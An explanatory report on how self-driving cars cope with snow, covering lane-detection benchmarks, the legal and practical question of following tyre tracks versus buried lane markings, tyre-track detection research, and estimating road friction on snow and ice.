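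The method's main weakness is its short range. The posts stand about 30 m apart, and the car often detects only one ahead. The researchers could extend the curve 10 m past the last post before the errors grew too large. That gives a lane of roughly 40 m at best, less than the 48 m the car in the earlier example needs to stop from 50 km/h on snow. Ploughed snow can also bury a post 1 m tall.

In *SnowPole Detection*, Bavirisetti, Kiss and colleagues (2025) labelled the snow poles in 1,954 real lidar images from a 4.2 km stretch of the E39 highway in Norway. The images cover forest, mountain and open ground, but most of the labelled poles are close to the car, so the set is a poor test of detecting distant poles. The 1,367 training images and 197 test images all come from this one short route, so the same poles could appear in both sets.

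### Photographs of real snow

Results on simulated benchmarks should be checked against real ones, but there are almost no real benchmarks for lane detection in snow. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 public lane datasets, of which only two contain any snow. BDD100k, a large American collection, includes images with falling snow, and *SnowyLane*, by the same group as the review, is the only one with snow covering the road. Of the 17 datasets with real recordings, 12 come from the United States or China.

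The nearest thing to a real test comes from Québec. In *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection*, Ortegon-Sarmiento, Paderewski and colleagues (2025) trained networks on real and synthetic images of their university's campus roads. Their best network reached an F1 score of 0.86 on snowy roads. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lane lines the software finds, and 1 is perfect. The score was 84% higher than the original network's, which was therefore about 0.47. The result agrees with *SnowyLane* about winter training, though one campus is a small sample of roads.

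Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues also report that UFLD's F1 score drops by 43% in "snow-like" scenes. These images contain no snow, but their lane markings are missing or hard to make out. In *SnowyLane*, the same network lost less than a quarter of its 2D accuracy in heavy snow. The measures differ, but a gap that wide suggests that *SnowyLane*'s simulated roads were unusually easy for the network.

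The same team tested whether a good lane display helps a human driver. Thirteen people completed drives in a virtual-reality version of the campus, with and without snow, and with and without help from a display of the lane and a beep when a tyre touched a line. They left their lane about half as often with the help, though the improvement in snow alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Because the detector ran too slowly for virtual reality, the display showed the true lane lines, so the experiment measured the benefit of a detector that makes no mistakes.

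Most benchmarks with real snow test semantic segmentation, a broader task in which software labels every pixel as road, pavement, car, sky and so on. The usual score for one class is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Well-known collections such as Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, have no class for lane markings, so these tests can show whether software finds the road but not whether it finds the lane.

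Their results differ widely. *IDD-AW* (2023), which uses images of Indian roads, found that the best model without snow training reached an mIoU of only 32% on snow, and that training on other kinds of bad weather hardly helped. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) started from a model trained on clear images and measured 78.6% in clear weather and 77.0% in snow. The later model was probably stronger, and it had been tuned on clear images from the same collection as the snow images, so less changed between training and test. Adding artificially altered images to its training raised the snow score by less than one point. Both papers use "snow" for whatever snow conditions were on the road when the images were taken.

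*Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test because it uses an image generator to repaint the same Cityscapes photographs in different weather. Under snow, IoU for terrain, meaning grass and similar ground, fell from 64.8 to 5.4, while IoU for roads and cars fell far less. A large fall in mIoU can therefore come mostly from classes that matter little for steering. Repainting the scenes as sunny also caused some of the biggest drops. Sunny streets are not hard to interpret, so some of that loss must come from the repainting itself, and the same may be true of the snow.

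Newer software finds the road well in real snow. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports a road IoU of about 92% for fast networks, compared with 97% in fog, and an overall mIoU of 72% to 74%. On a two-lane country road, finding the road is nearly enough to find the lane, because the software can divide the road in half. Finding the road helps much less when snow covers all four lanes of a freeway.

Lidar research gives the most direct measure of how far simulated snow can replace real snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained software to find cars in lidar scans and tested it on real snow from a Canadian dataset. The software scored 6.8 when trained only on clear weather. Training on simulated snow raised the score to 28.4, and training on clear scans plus real snowy ones raised it to 32.6, so simulation delivered more than four-fifths of the gain. The pattern was similar for trucks and pedestrians. However,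 the clear and snowy scans came from different sensors, which may explain part of the original low score. Cars are also solid objects that stand above the ground, whereas lane lines buried under snow give a simulator much less information.

*Snowy Scenes*, one of the larger real datasets now appearing, has more than 22,000 samples from snowy Finnish roads, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*. *Release of Snowy Scenes* lists 221,000 boxes around objects, along with labels for falling snow. CCAM names object detection, segmentation and the removal of snowflakes from lidar scans as tasks for the dataset, but not lane detection.

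### Buried paint as the correct answer

UFLD was the only network that could handle heavy snow after summer training, with a 2D accuracy of 0.62 and a safety score of 0.94. The Tübingen researchers attribute this to the roads, which all have two lanes of fixed width, so the network could learn that layout in summer and reproduce it in winter without detecting the lines. Knowing the layout is useful on a German country road, but on a road with a third lane, a narrow bridge or a diversion, the network would confidently draw a lane in the wrong place. The benchmark contains no images that would reveal this error.

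A more fundamental limit of *SnowyLane*, shared with the road tests, is that it always treats the painted lane as correct, even when snow hides the paint. Software that followed an improvised lane a metre to the left would fail the 2D and 3D tests, and the safety metric, which allows only 0.85 m on each side, would treat the car as leaving its lane. More simulated frames or more realistic snow would not fix this, because the problem is in the scoring.

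Someone would have to label where vehicles go, and a Finnish method developed for a different purpose shows that cars can collect such labels themselves. In *Trajectory-based Road Autolabeling with Lidar-Camera Fusion in Winter Conditions*, Alamikkotervo, Toikka and colleagues (2024) recorded a person driving suburban and country roads in February 2024. Their software marks the strip between the wheels as road, because the car has just driven there. It then extends the label outwards to points at about the same height, up to the first sharp rise, and to parts of the image that resemble the strip. A camera network trained on these labels found the road with an IoU of 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for one trained on 200 hand-labelled images and 67.3% for SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model.

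The method starts with the path a driver chose but then discards it, because the aim is to find the whole drivable surface. If the path were kept, a benchmark could use it as the correct answer in place of painted markings, although most traffic might take a different path. Researchers have already trained software to find tyre tracks in snow, as in Kim and Jeong's *Development of Robust Lane-Keeping Algorithm Using Snow Tire Track Recognition* (2024).

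Fixed cameras could supply images of other traffic. *ViSnow*, by Karaa, Ghazzai and Sboui, presents 294,000 images from traffic cameras in Montreal, collected over the winters of 2022 and 2023, by day and night and in clear weather, rain and snow. Because the cameras are fixed, they record the same road with and without real snow, a controlled comparison that simulators were meant to provide. But they view the street from a mast, so a network trained on their images would need more work before it could steer a car.

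## Where drivers go when the lines are covered

To score a car against the paths people drive instead of the painted lanes, researchers would have to know where those paths run. On a road under fresh snow, the first driver has to guess where the lane is from whatever still shows, such as signs, fences or the shape of the verge. The car's tyres leave two strips of pressed or cleared snow. The next driver has no better idea where the lane is, and will usually follow the strips because they are easy to see and have less snow to push through. After a few dozen cars, the strips are the most obvious guide on the road. If the first car ran half a metre too far left, the hundredth probably will too.

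### How the tracks form and move

Snow builds up beside the wheel tracks and discourages drivers from leaving them. A traffic column from Fraser Valley News Network, in British Columbia, describes a highway where slush had gathered everywhere except in the tracks. Most drivers did 60 to 65 km/h in a 90 km/h zone, while a few pickup drivers passed them in the left lane. The columnist advised anyone who found the slush too deep for a lane change to settle in behind the others.

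Snowploughs sometimes clear the middle of the road first. In *Fuller v. Schaff et al* (2009), a judge of the Supreme Court of Yukon described how a plough driver worked along the Alaska Highway one February morning in 2005, when 8 to 10 cm of new snow lay on packed snow and no markings were visible. The driver made his first pass southbound along the centre line, then turned round and ploughed along it northbound. Until a plough widens the ploughed strip, drivers in both directions have a reason to keep close to the middle of the road.

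Ploughing also builds banks that narrow the road, often more on one side than the other. Suppose a bank covers 1.2 m of the right-hand side of a road with two 3.5 m lanes. Drivers who share the remaining 5.8 m equally have 2.9 m each, which moves the middle of the right-hand lane 0.9 m to the left. A car 1.9 m wide that kept to the old middle would overlap the bank by 0.4 m. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests combining the width between the banks with the known number of lanes. This would find the new middle, as long as drivers share the space equally and the snow has not squeezed two lanes into one.

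The surface inside the tracks changes too. Tyres may wear through the snow to bare asphalt, which then has the best grip on the road. But *Wheel track glazing*, a page from Iowa's transport department, explains that warm tyres can also trap snow blowing along the ground, and that a slippery glaze of ice forms as more vehicles use the same tracks. Wind or heavy snowfall can fill the tracks in, and the next driver has to guess again where the lane is, perhaps differently.

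Few researchers have measured where people drive in these conditions. Takahashi, Shiraishi and Hagiwara (2023), in *Lateral Position of Vehicles on Road in Winter Conditions*, used video from a camera on a car to measure its distance from the centre of its lane. In winter the car ran well towards the shoulder, and more so on bends. The researchers suspect that drivers feared meeting an oncoming vehicle. Hayashi, Yagi and colleagues (2024), in *Visualization of vehicle lateral position in winter road environment using GNSS data*, used satellite positioning to show how vehicles change their sideways position on winter roads. That method could cover a whole city if enough vehicles took part, but an ordinary satellite receiver can be several metres out, so it would need corrected signals or averages over a great many passes.

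The Japanese drivers moved away from the centre line, but a plough that clears the centre first draws drivers towards it. Because the direction of the shift depends on the plough, the snowbanks and the oncoming traffic, a car's software cannot correct its map for snow by adding a fixed offset. *Tracking the Invisible* (2026), a paper on finding wheel tracks, adds that the new paths change the width of the lanes as well as their centres. Drivers in snowy places say that tracks commonly straddle two marked lanes, but no published study appears to have counted how often this happens.

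### Who has the right of way

A driver from Golden asked *What's Driving You Crazy*, the traffic column of the Colorado television station Denver7, who is in the right when ruts split two lanes, the driver who keeps to the marked lane or the one who stays in the ruts for grip. The Golden police and the Colorado State Patrol both told the columnist that a driver who stays where the marked lane would be is driving legally and has the right of way.

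Sergeant Matt Porter of the Golden police also doubted that the ruts give better grip. He said a rut may be icy and more slippery than untouched snow, which is the effect the Iowa department describes. Where drivers cannot see the markings, he advised them to keep as far right as the road allows and not to assume that the tracks follow the correct lane. He also told drivers to at least halve their speed on snow or ice, for example from 45 mph to 22 mph (72 to 35 km/h). At that speed, he thought, it would not matter whether they were in the ruts. Other officers said that police would rarely stop someone for straddling a lane in snow, but that lane position would count in deciding who was to blame for a crash.

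The road-safety website DriveSmartBC, in *Can't See The Lane Markings, do I Follow the Tracks?*, quotes a British Columbia judge's ruling in Wellington v Hopkins. The judge held that where a snow-covered highway has two clear sets of tracks, one for each direction, a driver may follow the set on his own side and expect oncoming drivers to keep to theirs, even if part of a track lies over the buried yellow line. The website cautions that drivers who can see the lines in places still have a duty to obey them.

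A much older case from the province seems to go the other way. In the British Columbia County Court's *Irizawa v. Corner* (1939), two vehicles collided on a bend in a road 22 feet (6.7 m) wide. Traffic had beaten down a single strip about 10 feet wide, with 7 or 8 feet of loose snow on the east side of it and 3 or 4 feet on the west. The middle of the strip was therefore about 2 feet (0.6 m) west of the middle of the road. A police corporal testified that the southbound driver was on the wrong side of the beaten strip. The judge measured from the middle of the whole road, since all 22 feet were easy to drive on. The 2-foot difference helped decide who paid, because the judge found that the northbound driver had failed to give up half of the road.

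The two rulings can be reconciled, because in Irizawa both directions shared one strip and had room to leave it, while in Wellington each direction had its own. A more recent case supports the idea that the established paths matter. DriveSmartBC's *When Snow Hides the Lines* describes a January 2014 crash on the Coquihalla Highway, in which a lorry driver pulled out to overtake, into the path of a car. It describes the road as having a light coat of compact snow and sand. The court held that lane rules still apply when snow covers the lines, and that drivers must not leave their "imaginary" lanes if that would affect another vehicle. In both this case and Wellington, the law protects a driver who holds a steady path from one who cuts across it.

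SlashGear's *Where Should You Drive When Snow Hides The Road Lines?* reports that the US federal manual on road markings sets standards for visible markings but has no rule about where to drive when they are covered. The article also quotes a spokesman for the British Columbia Highway Patrol telling drivers to do "the safest thing that is closest to the ordinary lane position". That is sensible advice for a person, but an engineer designing a self-driving car would have to turn it into numbers, such as how far the car may move from the ordinary position and how much extra safety would justify it. The answers may change at a state or provincial border.

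### When the map and the tracks disagree

On a road with two 3.5 m lanes in the same direction, traffic may wear a single track centred on the snow-covered line between them. A driverless taxi that finds its position from a map and drives in the middle of the right-hand lane would be 3.5/2 = 1.75 m from the centre of that track. If the taxi and a car in the track are both 1.9 m wide, their centres must be at least 1.9 m apart for them to pass without touching, so their paths overlap by 1.90 − 1.75 = 0.15 m, before counting the mirrors.

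Better localisation would not help, because the taxi's position estimate is correct. *Boreas Road Trip* reports an average sideways error of about 4 cm even on farm roads, where there is less to match than in the suburbs, and the disagreement here is 1.75 m.

The taxi also has uneven grip. If its wheels are a typical 1.6 m apart, the ruts lie 0.8 m either side of the dividing line, and the taxi's left and right wheels run 0.95 m and 2.55 m to the right of the line. Its left wheels would be on the edge of a rut and its right wheels in untouched snow, so hard braking would tend to swing it towards the side that grips better. The taxi could move 0.65 m further right to leave half a metre between itself and the track. It would still be inside its lane, with 15 cm to spare, but it would be driving in whatever the plough had pushed aside.

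A driver coming up behind in the ruts might think the taxi is in a separate lane and try to pass it. Under the Colorado police's answer, the taxi would be in the right, but the two vehicles would still collide.

Even so, following the map keeps the car in its legal lane, and it works on an empty road where nobody has left any tracks. It ought to be most useful when a driver can see nothing. In the Yukon case, an oncoming pickup driver met the snow cloud behind the plough on a blind bend, lost every reference point and crossed the centre line. The next thing he saw was a pair of headlights. A map would have given the software the shape of the bend. But falling snow weakens lidar, as Rajamani notes in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, and a plough's cloud is much thicker than ordinary snowfall. The car might have to fall back on radar, which was less accurate in Toronto but still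 good enough to stay in a lane.

Map-following also fails where a snowbank blocks the mapped lane or where there are too few landmarks to locate the car. Software can usually detect both problems. It has more trouble detecting a conflict between the mapped lane and the ruts other drivers are following, because the sensor readings match the map and no error appears.

A car that follows the tracks would avoid that conflict by going where everyone else goes. This works only if there are tracks and only one plausible set of them. At a junction or a motorway exit, tracks fork and cross, and some lead into driveways. A car that follows a glazed rut also gives up grip. The most dangerous case is a two-way road with one shared strip down the middle, as in Irizawa. Human drivers use the strip until they see someone coming and then both move right, but software that can only follow tracks would stay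 in it. In the Yukon crash, a driver entering the bend could see 151 m ahead, and the plough and the oncoming pickup were closing at 39.5 m per second. Two vehicles meeting there in a shared strip would have less than four seconds to move apart.

The remaining option is to follow the vehicle ahead, as some driver assistance already does for short stretches. That vehicle is solid, warm and easy for radar to detect, and its driver has already worked out where to go. It may also turn off, or slide into a ditch. SlashGear cites advice to leave a gap in snow of at least five seconds, or about 70 m at 50 km/h, and eight to ten seconds in extreme conditions. A car that aimed straight at a leader 70 m ahead on a bend with a radius of 200 m would cut inside the leader's path by up to 70²/(8 × 200), or about 3 m, which is nearly a full lane. The software therefore has to record where the leader has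 been and steer along that trail, which requires measuring the leader's sideways position precisely from far behind.

In the early days of Tesla's Autosteer, Electrek reported on a video in which a Model S kept its path in snow while often detecting neither lane markings nor a car ahead. Tesla had designed the feature to bridge short gaps in the markings and did not recommend using it on such roads. One owner's video shows that a car can keep its path for a while with very little information, but not how often it would fail.

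On the example road, averaging these policies would be worse than choosing either of the first two. The car would drive halfway between the map position and the track, 0.875 m from each. Its left wheels would run along the hump between the ruts and its right wheels well outside them, so it would lose the grip of the ruts, and its path would overlap that of a car in the ruts by about a metre.

A more promising approach is to use the map for what snow doesn't change, such as the number of lanes, their direction and the position of the next exit, and to use tracks and traffic to decide where within that space the car should go. On the example road, the choice depends on how busy it is. If a steady line of cars is using the ruts, joining it removes the side-by-side conflict, at the risk of being blamed in Colorado if something goes wrong. If the road is nearly empty, keeping to the marked lane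 has little downside. Unless vehicles can coordinate their choice of lane, each one has to make this judgement separately.

### Teaching software to find the tracks

A car has to detect tracks before it can follow them. According to Fortune, Ryan Eustice, a University of Michigan engineer working on Ford's tests of stored maps in Michigan snow, said in 2016 that teaching driverless cars to follow the paths people make was "really hard". He also said that a car able to drive anywhere in any weather was still a "Holy Grail".

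The Western Michigan team that had tested a commercial lane camera in Kalamazoo took up the problem a few years later. Goberville and colleagues picked 1,500 video frames in which tyre tracks were visible and outlined the left and right tracks by hand. They shrank each frame to 256 × 256 pixels and kept a fixed patch of 3,099 pixels, about 5% of the image, where the road usually appears. Then they trained simple models on 1,200 of the frames to decide whether each pixel belonged to a track, and tested them on the other 300. They tried six kinds of model, each with four sets of inputs.

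The score is the overlap between predicted and true track pixels. The researchers call it mIoU, but it matches their reported precision and recall only if it is the IoU for the tracks alone, without the background. Linear regression is left out below because its scores are identical to logistic regression's in every row, which may be a copying error.

| Model | Brightness only | Brightness and position | Colour only | Colour and position |
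|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Decision tree | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests), scored highest. The team preferred a single decision tree because it scored almost as well and ran about 96 times faster.

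These scores are less impressive than they look. The published figures imply that tracks filled about 53% of the patch, so a model that labelled every pixel as track would score 0.53. Using brightness alone scores 0.76. The frames were also sampled at five per second, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical. If the team split them at random, many test frames would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

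The best models all use pixel position, meaning the row and column of each pixel in the image. Position indicates where tracks usually appear in the image but contains no information about the snow. A person was presumably driving the research car in the tracks, so they would nearly always appear in the same place, and a model can score well by learning that place. It would then be least reliable when the car had drifted out of the tracks, which is when a steering system most needs to locate them.

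The paper's abstract instead states that the best model made confident detections in 83% of all frames with tyre tracks, compared with under 1% for the commercial system. The results contain no count of frames, only the pixel overlap of 0.83, so the two percentages measure different things. The frames also differ, because the commercial camera ran in whatever conditions the winter brought, while the models were given only images chosen for their visible tracks. The comparison therefore does not show that tracks are 80 times easier to find than lane lines.

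Kadav, Goberville and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up paper also titled *Tire track identification*, replaced the simple models with a U-Net, a neural network that compresses an image to extract its main features and then expands it to label every pixel. The U-Net needs no fixed patch or position inputs. Its overlap with the true tracks was 93%, apparently on the training images, and 88% on the validation images. It ran at about 350 frames per second, which is fast enough for driving.

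Yet the same paper gives the network an mIoU of 65%, against 83% for the older decision tree. The researchers explain that the tree looked only at the patch of road, while the network had to label the whole image, and they warn that the tree would do badly if the shape of the road changed. That criticism of the tree is fair but doesn't explain the 65%. A network with 98% of pixels correct and an 88% overlap on the tracks must have an even higher overlap on the background, so its mIoU should be above 90%. The 65% may come from a calculation mistake or from different images. The descriptions of the data give three different splits between training and test images, so they don't show which.

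Both papers also study an easy version of the task. The roads were two-lane routes in Kalamazoo that the city seldom clears, and the researchers chose frames with a distinct boundary between tarmac and snow. The models learned to find dark strips on a white road, which is a different problem from finding the white tracks in packed snow that are common on colder roads.

In 2024, Kim and Jeong turned detected tracks into a line for a car to follow. They labelled frames from three online videos, which showed a mountain road in Sichuan, a night-time blizzard and a snowy day in the Swiss Alps. Adding flipped, blurred or brightened copies of each frame tripled the set to 4,948 images. They then trained the object detector YOLOv5 on these images and 7,152 ordinary road scenes, so that it would detect tracks and still detect cars.

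Their method converts the detected tracks into a view from above and thins each to its centre line. It then groups the points on those lines, fits a curve to each group and picks the pair of curves most likely to be the car's own left and right tracks. If only one track is visible, it places the other at the last measured spacing. If neither is visible, it gives no line, which is the right behaviour for software that steers.

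The midpoint between the two tracks becomes the centre of the lane, described by

y = a₂x² + a₁x + a₀,

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y the sideways position of the lane centre. The number a₀ is how far the car is from the centre now, a₁ is the angle between the car and the lane, and a₂ describes the bend. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, keeps the three up to date between images. As the car moves at speed v and turns at rate γ, it predicts that a₀ changes at the rate v·a₁ and a₁ at the rate 2v·a₂ + γ, while a₂ stays the same. At 10 m/s, for example, an angle of 0.03 moves the car 0.3 m sideways every second. The filter then corrects the prediction with the newest tracks, so that one ragged or missing track does not jerk the line sideways.

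The detector had a precision of 0.907 and a recall of 0.735, so about nine in ten of its detections were correct and it missed about a quarter of what it should have found. Kim and Jeong appear to have made the altered copies before dividing the images into training and test sets, in which case versions of the same frame could be in both. They show the lane line in six scenes, including some with sharp bends or tracks from the opposite lane, and it looks plausible in all of them. They did not measure its error in centimetres or steer a car with it.

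The method also treats the nearest pair of tracks as the car's own lane. On a two-way road where both directions share one pair of tracks down the middle, it would place the lane centre on the dividing line and steer the car towards oncoming traffic. Neither the filter nor a better detector would correct this, because the tracks are real. The software would need to use a map, the snowbanks or the signs to work out how wide the road is and which half the car should be in.

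Newer work focuses on the tracks that ordinary cameras miss. *Tracking the Invisible* describes a detector that combines a colour camera with a thermal one, which records heat instead of visible light. Its training is self-supervised, so people don't have to outline tracks by hand. It could therefore be trained on far more roads than Kalamazoo's 1,500 frames or three online videos cover, including those where the snow in the tracks is as white as the snow around them.

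## Estimating grip on snow and ice

Software that finds tyre tracks in snow gives a car a path to follow but does not measure how quickly the car could stop on it. A pale rut may be firm snow or polished ice. The planner needs a value for the friction coefficient, μ, preferably before the car reaches the slippery part, but no cheap sensor measures μ directly.

### Stopping distance

The tyres of a car of mass m can push against the road with a force of at most μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives the hardest possible braking, μg. A car that brakes that hard from speed v stops in

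d = v²/(2μg).

*Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2024) reports μ readings from an optical road sensor driven 1,538 km in Finland. The readings clustered around 0.82 on dry roads and 0.35 on snowy ones. The lowest, about 0.1, came from ice and very deep water. The table uses rounded values and includes an additional value of 0.25 for slicker snow.

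| Surface | μ | Braking from 30 km/h | From 50 km/h | From 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 4 m | 12 m | 31 m |
| Snow | 0.35 | 10 m | 28 m | 72 m |
| Slicker snow | 0.25 | 14 m | 39 m | 101 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 35 m | 98 m | 252 m |

These distances are measured from when the brakes take hold and assume a level road. A 5% downhill slope has the same effect as lowering μ by about 0.05, which barely changes the braking distance on dry asphalt but doubles it on ice.

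A planner that overestimates the friction coefficient μ by 0.05 on dry asphalt underestimates the stopping distance from 50 km/h by less than a metre. On ice, the same error gives a predicted stopping distance of 66 m when the car needs 98 m. An average error for all road conditions is therefore of little use for judging estimates on ice.

Emergency braking systems in today's cars mostly don't estimate grip. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) reports that they assume dry-road friction when they calculate the time to a collision, to avoid false alarms. A car travelling at 50 km/h that began braking 12 m from a stationary car would hit it at 37.5 km/h on snow and 47 km/h on ice.

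### Reading grip from the tyres

A tyre has to slip slightly to produce any force. Longitudinal slip is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, divided by the speed of the car. If the car is moving at 50 km/h and the tyre's surface is turning at 48 km/h, the slip is 4%. As the car brakes harder, slip and force rise together, at first almost in proportion. The force then rises more slowly until it reaches a peak, which sets μ. Beyond that peak, the tyre slides.

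However, the early part of the curve looks much the same on many surfaces. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² uses a force of about a tenth of the car's weight, so it shows only that μ is at least 0.1, which rules out little except very slippery ice. To confirm directly that μ is at least 0.35, the car would have to brake at 3.4 m/s², which could be dangerous on a snowy road with another car close behind. Researchers have also tried to infer μ from the slope of this early part, but the slope is hard to measure at low slip, and it changes with the tyre's temperature, wear and pressure as well as with the road.

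Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, gets round some of this by waiting until the drive is over. The method, called FrictionMap, uses signals that most modern cars can record, such as satellite position, acceleration, wheel speeds, steering angle and engine torque. A Kalman filter and a second pass backwards through the data estimate the car's motion, the forces on its tyres and their slip. The software then discards every moment when the combined forward and sideways slip was below 15%, because the tyres were probably not near their limit. For the moments that remain, it calculates

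μ = √(Fx² + Fy²)/Fz,

where Fx and Fy are the forward and sideways forces on the tyre and Fz is the weight on it. It divides the route into 20 m pieces and keeps the five highest values in each. Finally, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through scattered points and widens its margin of error where they are sparse, fills in the rest of the route.

On a simulated drive over patches of different grip, FrictionMap's average error was 0.05, while eight versions of the usual live filters had errors of 0.10 to 0.29. Most of the difference among the eight came from whether they ignored a tyre when its slip was too small to distinguish from sensor noise. Those that did had errors of 0.10 to 0.14, and those that kept updating had errors of 0.26 or more.

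Ojala made the simulated car accelerate, brake and swerve hard so that the tyres would reach their limit, and expects worse results from normal driving. Careful winter drivers avoid such manoeuvres, so they would contribute the least data. In *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of tyre sensing, Danci, Burnete and colleagues (2026) also found that methods relying on the car's motion alone often work poorly in steady driving. None of the 23 studies they classified included tests on public roads in uncontrolled traffic.

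Machine learning may extract more information about grip from steady driving. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, two of whom work at the tyre maker Goodyear, used data from about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. It was mostly gentle driving on public roads, in an electric car with winter tyres, and an optical sensor provided the reference labels. The better of their two models uses four seconds of data at a time and relies mainly on how fast the slip is changing and how the speeds of the driven and undriven wheels compare. It detected 92% of the slippery cases and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others.

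These figures are probably too high, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A new four-second window starts every tenth of a second, so neighbouring windows share 3.9 seconds of data. The researchers split the data by window rather than by drive, so nearly identical data could appear in both training and testing. Both models seemed to work on separate drives, but the paper gives no error rates for those. The researchers also left out wet roads and slush, so the results don't show whether the model can distinguish a wet road from an icy one. The smoothing that steadies its output delays a warning by about three seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m.

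The most realistic error figure for a tyre-based method comes from road tests of a commercial system by NIRA Dynamics, which collects data while cars accelerate or brake. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (Langstrand and Rabi, 2023) reports these tests, which come from a bachelor's thesis. Over 21 runs by a single car on snow and ice, the typical error averaged about 15% of the friction that a special measuring wheel recorded. At μ = 0.25, an overestimate of that size would give a calculated stopping distance from 50 km/h of 34 m instead of 39 m. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the estimate applies to road that the car has already driven over.

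### Classifying the surface ahead

Cameras, lidar and other optical sensors can assess a surface before the tyres reach it. Many camera systems first assign the road to a class, such as dry or snowy, and then look up a friction value for that class. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier system of this kind for roadside cameras in Wyoming, which classified at least 97% of its validation images correctly. Its classes were dry, snowy, and wet or slushy, with none for ice. Friction can also vary widely within a class. From 50 km/h, a car needs 11 m more to stop on snow with μ = 0.25 than on snow with μ = 0.35.

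Maanpää and colleagues trained a neural network to predict μ, rather than a class, for every pixel of the road ahead. Its inputs were images from a colour camera and thermal cameras, and the strength of the lidar reflections. For training, they used an optical sensor on the car, which measures laser reflections at three wavelengths, estimates how much water, ice and snow lies on the road, and calculates the grip from that. The researchers projected its readings for the next 50 m onto each camera image. This gave training values only along a thin line, so the network had to learn to extend them to the rest of the road.

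The network's typical error in μ was about 0.06 on the test images and 0.10 to 0.11 on three separate drives. The separate drives are the fairer test because the test images were taken on the same days as the training images and a short distance away, so the network could have learned what the light looked like on a slippery day. On one of the drives, in the dark and in falling snow, the error was 0.097. The sensor's readings on that drive varied around their average by 0.104, so assuming the average μ everywhere would have been nearly as accurate. Extra sensors did help on another snowy drive, cutting the error from 0.15 with the camera alone to 0.11 with all three sensors.

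All of these errors are measured against the optical sensor, not a braking tyre. The researchers call 0.1 an optimistic assumption for the sensor's own accuracy. Friction instruments tend to agree on grippy roads but not on slippery ones, so the reference values are least reliable on the surfaces that matter most.

Fixed cameras can cover a road continuously. Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024), in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, trained and tested a model on 48,791 images from 31 sites on Finnish roads, taken in February and March 2023 and paired with readings from roadside optical sensors. They tested the model only on sites it had not been trained on. The average error was 0.15 after they rescaled the sensors' range of 0.09 to 0.82 to run from 0 to 1, which is about 0.11 on the original scale. Some cameras stood up to 1.5 km from their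 sensor, which probably accounts for part of the error.

Black ice is harder to recognize. *A Novel Concrete-Based Sensor for Detection of Ice and Water* describes it as a thin, transparent layer through which the pavement shows. A camera can therefore easily mistake it for a wet or dry road. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) says thin ice may be more dangerous than thick ice because it is harder to detect. If software assigns μ = 0.7 to a wet-looking road that is really ice with μ = 0.1, the car needs seven times the braking distance it planned for.

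A thermal camera alone can't show whether a road is icy, because a road below freezing may still be dry. Lidar can help, since water and ice absorb its light differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested radar in *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models*. They put 15 cm blocks of asphalt and concrete in a climate chamber and made six surfaces on them: dry, wet, thin ice, ice, snow and sludge. Their neural network identified about 99% of all samples correctly, and nearly the same share of the thin ice samples.

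This is the best result here for telling thin ice from water, but the radar measured from 17 cm away. A car's radar would have to do this tens of metres ahead, where the beam meets the road at a shallow angle and most of it bounces away from the car. The data also came from repeated measurements of small blocks in still air. The radar signal differed between ice and water in this experiment, but a moving car may not be able to detect the difference.

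### Forecasts and shared readings

Weather data and earlier cars' readings can warn of ice that a car's own sensors cannot detect. Panahandeh, Ek and Mohammadiha (2017) tested this in *Road Friction Estimation for Connected Vehicles using Supervised Machine Learning*, with connected Volvos in Gothenburg, Sweden, from November 2015 to October 2016. The cars estimated friction from wheel slip. The trained models used several hours of these readings, along with temperature, humidity, rain and snow data from weather stations, to predict whether a stretch of road would be slippery up to two hours later. They report error rates of 20% to 30%.

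Those error rates can be compared with the error rate of a model that always makes the same prediction. On the first of three road segments, 281 of the 400 readings were slippery, so always predicting "slippery" would be wrong 30% of the time. The researchers' neural network did modestly better, with an error rate of 19% for current conditions and 23% for two hours ahead. On the second segment, most readings were not slippery, and always predicting "not slippery" would be wrong 27% of the time. The best model was only about one percentage point better, and the neural network correctly predicted just a quarter of the slippery readings half an hour ahead. On the third segment, error rates ranged from 35% to 48%, compared with 47% for a constant prediction.

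The forecasts were poor for individual stretches, probably because weather stations are far apart and ice can form on a single shaded bend. The models were also trained on only a few hundred readings per segment. Such forecasts seem better suited to deciding where to send a gritting lorry than to setting a car's speed. Aurora, a partnership of highway agencies, examined the use of connected-car readings for winter maintenance in its *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024).

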